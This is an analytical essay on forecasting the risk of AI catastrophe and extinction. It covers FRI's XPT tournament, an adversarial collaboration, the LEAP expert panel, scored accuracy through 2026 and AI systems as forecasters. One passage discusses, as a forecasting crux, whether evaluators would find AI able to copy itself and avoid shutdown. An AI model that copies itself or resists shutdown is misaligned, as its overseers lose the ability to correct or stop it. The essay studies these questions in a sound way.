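FRI made fairly modest claims about what the tournament could show. In a post on the AI results, Hadshar noted that there was little evidence on whether superforecasters' accuracy carried over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. When a reader asked why a tournament on existential risk covered extinction but not humanity losing control of its future, someone who had worked on the project guessed that extinction was easier to define, and said a follow-up study would cover a wider range of outcomes.

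In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger acknowledged that both groups might be wrong. He wanted to put their probabilities side by side so that people could say how far they disagreed with each group and what they thought it had missed. That is a sensible use of the results, but it doesn't solve Alexander's problem, because readers can't work out from a list of other people's probabilities how far to move their own towards them.

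### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had already run the follow-up study when Alexander wrote his essay. The study took place in April and May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and FRI published the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024. The summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, describes how 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why. They read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

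This time the question was about existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. The journalist Matthews (2024) explained in Vox that it included a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
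| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's forecast fell by five percentage points and the sceptics' rose only slightly, but each changed by a fifth of its starting value. Many participants said that something other than the study's arguments had changed their forecasts.

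The study largely answers the complaint about engagement. The sceptics each spent about two working weeks on it, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this moderate evidence against the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't engaged or understood each other. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't easily explain why the sceptics in this study stayed near 0.1%. Two of them had also taken part in the XPT and thought this study was better, one because it went deeper into the disagreements and the other partly because the experts seemed stronger.

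It is weaker evidence about the XPT's other participants. FRI chose the two camps because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, referred some of the concerned experts, and others came through the wider effective altruism community. If either group engaged too little, it was more likely the concerned group, whose median member spent less than half as long on the project as the other group's. FRI suggests that longer contact or meetings in person might work better.

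Both groups expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would take after that to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics added that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities, and that there would be a long tail of jobs only humans could do.

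Much of the dispute was about timing, as the median dates of 2045 and 2450 suggest. There had been some sign of this in the survey after the XPT. If AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. The two sides nearly agreed about the next thousand years, but that question also counted major falls in population and very low well-being, so both could think a bad outcome likely and still disagree about extinction.

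FRI asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments, would take such a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. FRI calculated that the answer would close only 1.2 points, or about 5%, of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair.

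Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weaker cruxes. This poses a problem for Alexander's argument from the cost of training GPT-4, since people who already expect powerful AI have little reason to become much more afraid when it seems slightly nearer. A stronger crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, and a group whose members all wait for each other can keep the same view for a long time.

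The groups also had different worldviews. The sceptics expected change to be slow, as it usually has been. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and feared that a more intelligent species would likewise drive humans to extinction. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

One reader of the study thought this last difference was unavoidable, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one's failure to move good forecasters even to 1% or 2% was a very bad sign. That is a fair point against confidence in 20%, if superforecasters are good judges of such arguments.

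## How the forecasts have fared, 2025–2026

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. (The total apparently counts each date in a question separately.) The results appeared that September in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities they had given to four AI results that then happened:

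| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were also wrong, but less so, since they had thought each result two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply those ratios, making the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI models were improving. If we treat the results as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of about three.

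These figures count against the superforecasters on AI, but their defenders can cite the rest of the study. Across all subjects, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

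So in both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more wrong about AI and less wrong about hydrogen. This looks more like a general habit than special insight into either subject. Expecting little change often makes forecasts more accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

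The best evidence for deferring to the tournament is that the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The XPT's headline figures are medians, while Alexander's 33% was one person's estimate. But the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Taking a median also can't remove an error that most forecasters share, and most of these forecasters made the same error about AI.

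Short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about extinction. But the accuracy scores covered everything from bioweapons to carbon capture, and an excellent understanding of AI would have helped little on most of the questions. The result therefore doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally good judges of AI. Even a reader who trusted the AI specialists completely would only adopt their 3% estimate for extinction, which is still far below Alexander's figure.

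More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. The more likely outcome is that he doesn't, which would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 and so give us almost no evidence about which group to believe.

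### A larger panel

FRI has meanwhile put similar questions to different people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Unlike the XPT's participants, LEAP's panellists don't debate in teams.

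The ninth round, in May and June 2026, was about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' overall medians in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and their forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT's AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
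| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' figure for 2100 is less than half what it was in the XPT, even though AI advanced faster over those four years than nearly everyone had predicted. This doesn't mean that any expert became less worried, because the two panels differ. The XPT had about 30 AI specialists, drawn from a pool with strong links to effective altruism, while LEAP's panel is more than ten times as large and includes many economists. We would expect a broader panel to give a lower median if some of the original gap came from who volunteered in 2022.

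The wording is a less likely explanation, because both studies defined a catastrophe in the same way. But LEAP asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", which may have led some panellists to leave out, for example, a nuclear war that AI had made more likely. LEAP's catastrophe question did not cover extinction, so there is no new expert median to compare with the XPT's 3%.

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median expert gave a 90% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe. In LEAP's written explanations, both sides agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into acting.

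FRI's first LEAP report gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but that figure can't be used to weight the rapid forecast when combining it with the slow one. The survey had asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how probable each scenario was. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and someone who thought that result only slightly more likely than not could both have answered 23%. FRI corrected the report after a reader pointed out the problem, and the correction doesn't affect the catastrophe medians.

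FRI's summary gives no superforecaster median for AI catastrophe, so we can't say directly whether the gap has narrowed. If the superforecasters still said 2.13% for 2100, as in the XPT, the experts' figure would now be a little over twice theirs, down from nearly six times in 2022, entirely because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about a smaller disaster, giving a 70% chance of one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. The two groups could still disagree widely about the risk of 800 million deaths.

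The evidence of convergence is better on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth round, from April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the previous summer. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months.

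LEAP first asked about AGI in the same round, so it has no earlier forecasts to compare. It asked when most panellists would agree that AI could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the XPT, the superforecasters had put a somewhat similar milestone 14 years later than the experts.

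Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If we include it, the experts' probability of AGI reaches 50% around 2057. This is when their probability assuming AGI arrives this century reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). They put that probability at 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. Alexander expects AGI much sooner. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

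### Who has been right about AI

LEAP's experts have already repeated some of the XPT's mistakes. In the fifth round, their median forecast was that the best AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

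Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist and co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored several groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

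The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey in which the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score by September was 94%.

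Todd's scoring is informal. He chose the examples and was one of the forecasters he graded. Company leaders also make many vague predictions, which a sympathetic judge could count as correct. But nearly all the misses were underestimates, for revenue as well as test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

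However, most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. This matters for the argument about extinction because many of the XPT's sceptics expected powerful AI but doubted that it would quickly transform society. A score of 94% on FrontierMath counts much less against people who think institutions change slowly than against people who thought AI would stall.

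Thomas Larsen draws a stronger conclusion than Todd. He is one of the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Alexander also worked on, and he argues that superforecasters' views on AI risk should hardly change anybody's mind. He accepts four main reasons for deferring to people:

- they have a good record in exactly the field in question;
- they come from a profession that strongly selects for correct beliefs, as mathematics does because proofs can be checked;
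- they repeatedly make arguments that turn out to be sound;
- they are much more intelligent than you and probably honest.

Larsen thinks superforecasters fail all four tests on AI. Their record on benchmarks is poor, and their skill at geopolitics doesn't seem to carry over. The ones he has met were reasonable people who knew little about AI and relied on the low base rate of extinction from new technology. He thinks this is the wrong base rate because a superintelligence would be more like a new, smarter species than a new machine.

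In the best reply to Larsen, a critic accepts the poor record on benchmarks but questions how much follows from it. A forecast of AI risk depends on regulation, how fast businesses adopt the technology and how people respond to accidents, as well as what AI can do, and nobody has a proven record on all of these. If there are no real experts, Larsen's own judgement is less reliable as well as the superforecasters', and people in this position tend to give their own opinions too much extra weight. The critic also thought Larsen was judging the superforecasters' arguments by views that the superforecasters dispute. Larsen answered that anyone who uses the third test has to rely on their own judgement of the arguments.

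He is right about that, but his first test is a bigger problem for his argument. If a good record has to be in exactly the right field, then success at predicting the speed of AI progress doesn't qualify anyone to predict extinction. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. That is a good reason to prefer its forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but it doesn't support its forecasts about whether AI will kill everyone. Ignorance also can't explain all of the superforecasters' doubts, since the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their minds.

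### AI systems as forecasters

In spring 2025, Metaculus's professional forecasters were still beating its AI bots by about 20 points on the site's scale, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models.

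Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison relied on superforecasters' answers that FRI had last collected in 2024, from individuals working mostly alone with little chance to revise. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep updating their forecasts. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts had correlated almost perfectly with the market prices it was shown, so some systems may mainly be copying those prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but its first objection is sound, and FRI lists the old baseline among its caveats.

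The baseline matters less in a live contest. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that by late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to humans and bots, including first. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and he now thinks they are close. (He works with one of the companies that make them.)

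FRI has begun to use such systems to forecast AI risk, the question the XPT struggled with. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, which asks four leading AI models each week for the probability of various disasters and publishes the median. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a short rationale with its numbers. At launch, the median for an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

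These numbers are higher than those of LEAP's experts and very close to those of the XPT's AI specialists. That agreement may not be independent, because the XPT's results have been public since 2023 and a model that researches the risk of AI catastrophe may well find them. If it does, anyone who combines AIRO's forecast with the specialists' will count the same opinions twice.

Success at ordinary forecasting also gives little reason to expect success on this question. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, Alexander wrote that it would be foolish to doubt AI forecasters on questions such as who will win an election, but that we know much less about how they handle events that are distant, affect all of society or are "truly weird". He had asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks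 on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. In June he had put the chance of a well-designed US–Chinese pause before AI becomes unstoppable at about 40%. The questions aren't identical, but they are similar enough for the difference to be uncomfortable.

Alexander decided that the treaty was outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's stubbornness. He had faced the same choice in 2023, with superforecasters instead of software. This time he had somewhat better grounds, since he could point out that AI experts had often beaten superforecasters at predicting AI.

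Alexander thinks long-range questions may be answerable in principle. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he suggests that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may depend mainly on facts about AI and economics that a sufficiently intelligent forecaster could work out, whereas sport is designed to be unpredictable. Extinction might also be predictable in this way, but a forecaster who had worked out the answer would still be unable to prove it to others beforehand.

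In November, Alexander (2026) set out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* what researchers would need to test before trusting AI systems more widely. This includes conditional questions, such as whether a stock-market crash would become more or less likely if a certain party won an election. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these. Causal questions are harder still, because a party might come to power during a bad economy that it did not cause. FRI is testing causal questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

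The third kind is about AI, which Alexander calls "a forecasting anomaly". Both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. AIRO's forecasts are about AI and mostly about the distant future, the areas where Alexander thinks such systems are least proven. If the models underestimate AI progress as people do, their estimates of the danger may be too low. When FRI asked each model to assume that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model expected, the forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%.

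Alexander's own estimate of the risk from AI has fallen since his essay on the tournament, from 33% to about 20%. In *My AI Opinions* he writes that language models have turned out surprisingly friendly, and that AI may be able to help make AI safe before it becomes too powerful to stop. The 20% is his estimate of the chance that AI eliminates humanity. If it doesn't, he sees a 30% chance that the future goes permanently wrong in some other way, such as a lasting dictatorship, which would bring the total risk of either outcome to 44%.

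He also noticed that his 40% chance of a pause ought to lower the 20% to perhaps 12%. He kept it at 20%, partly because pauses are most likely in worlds that were already safer and partly because a pause may only postpone the danger. But he conceded that he might be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.
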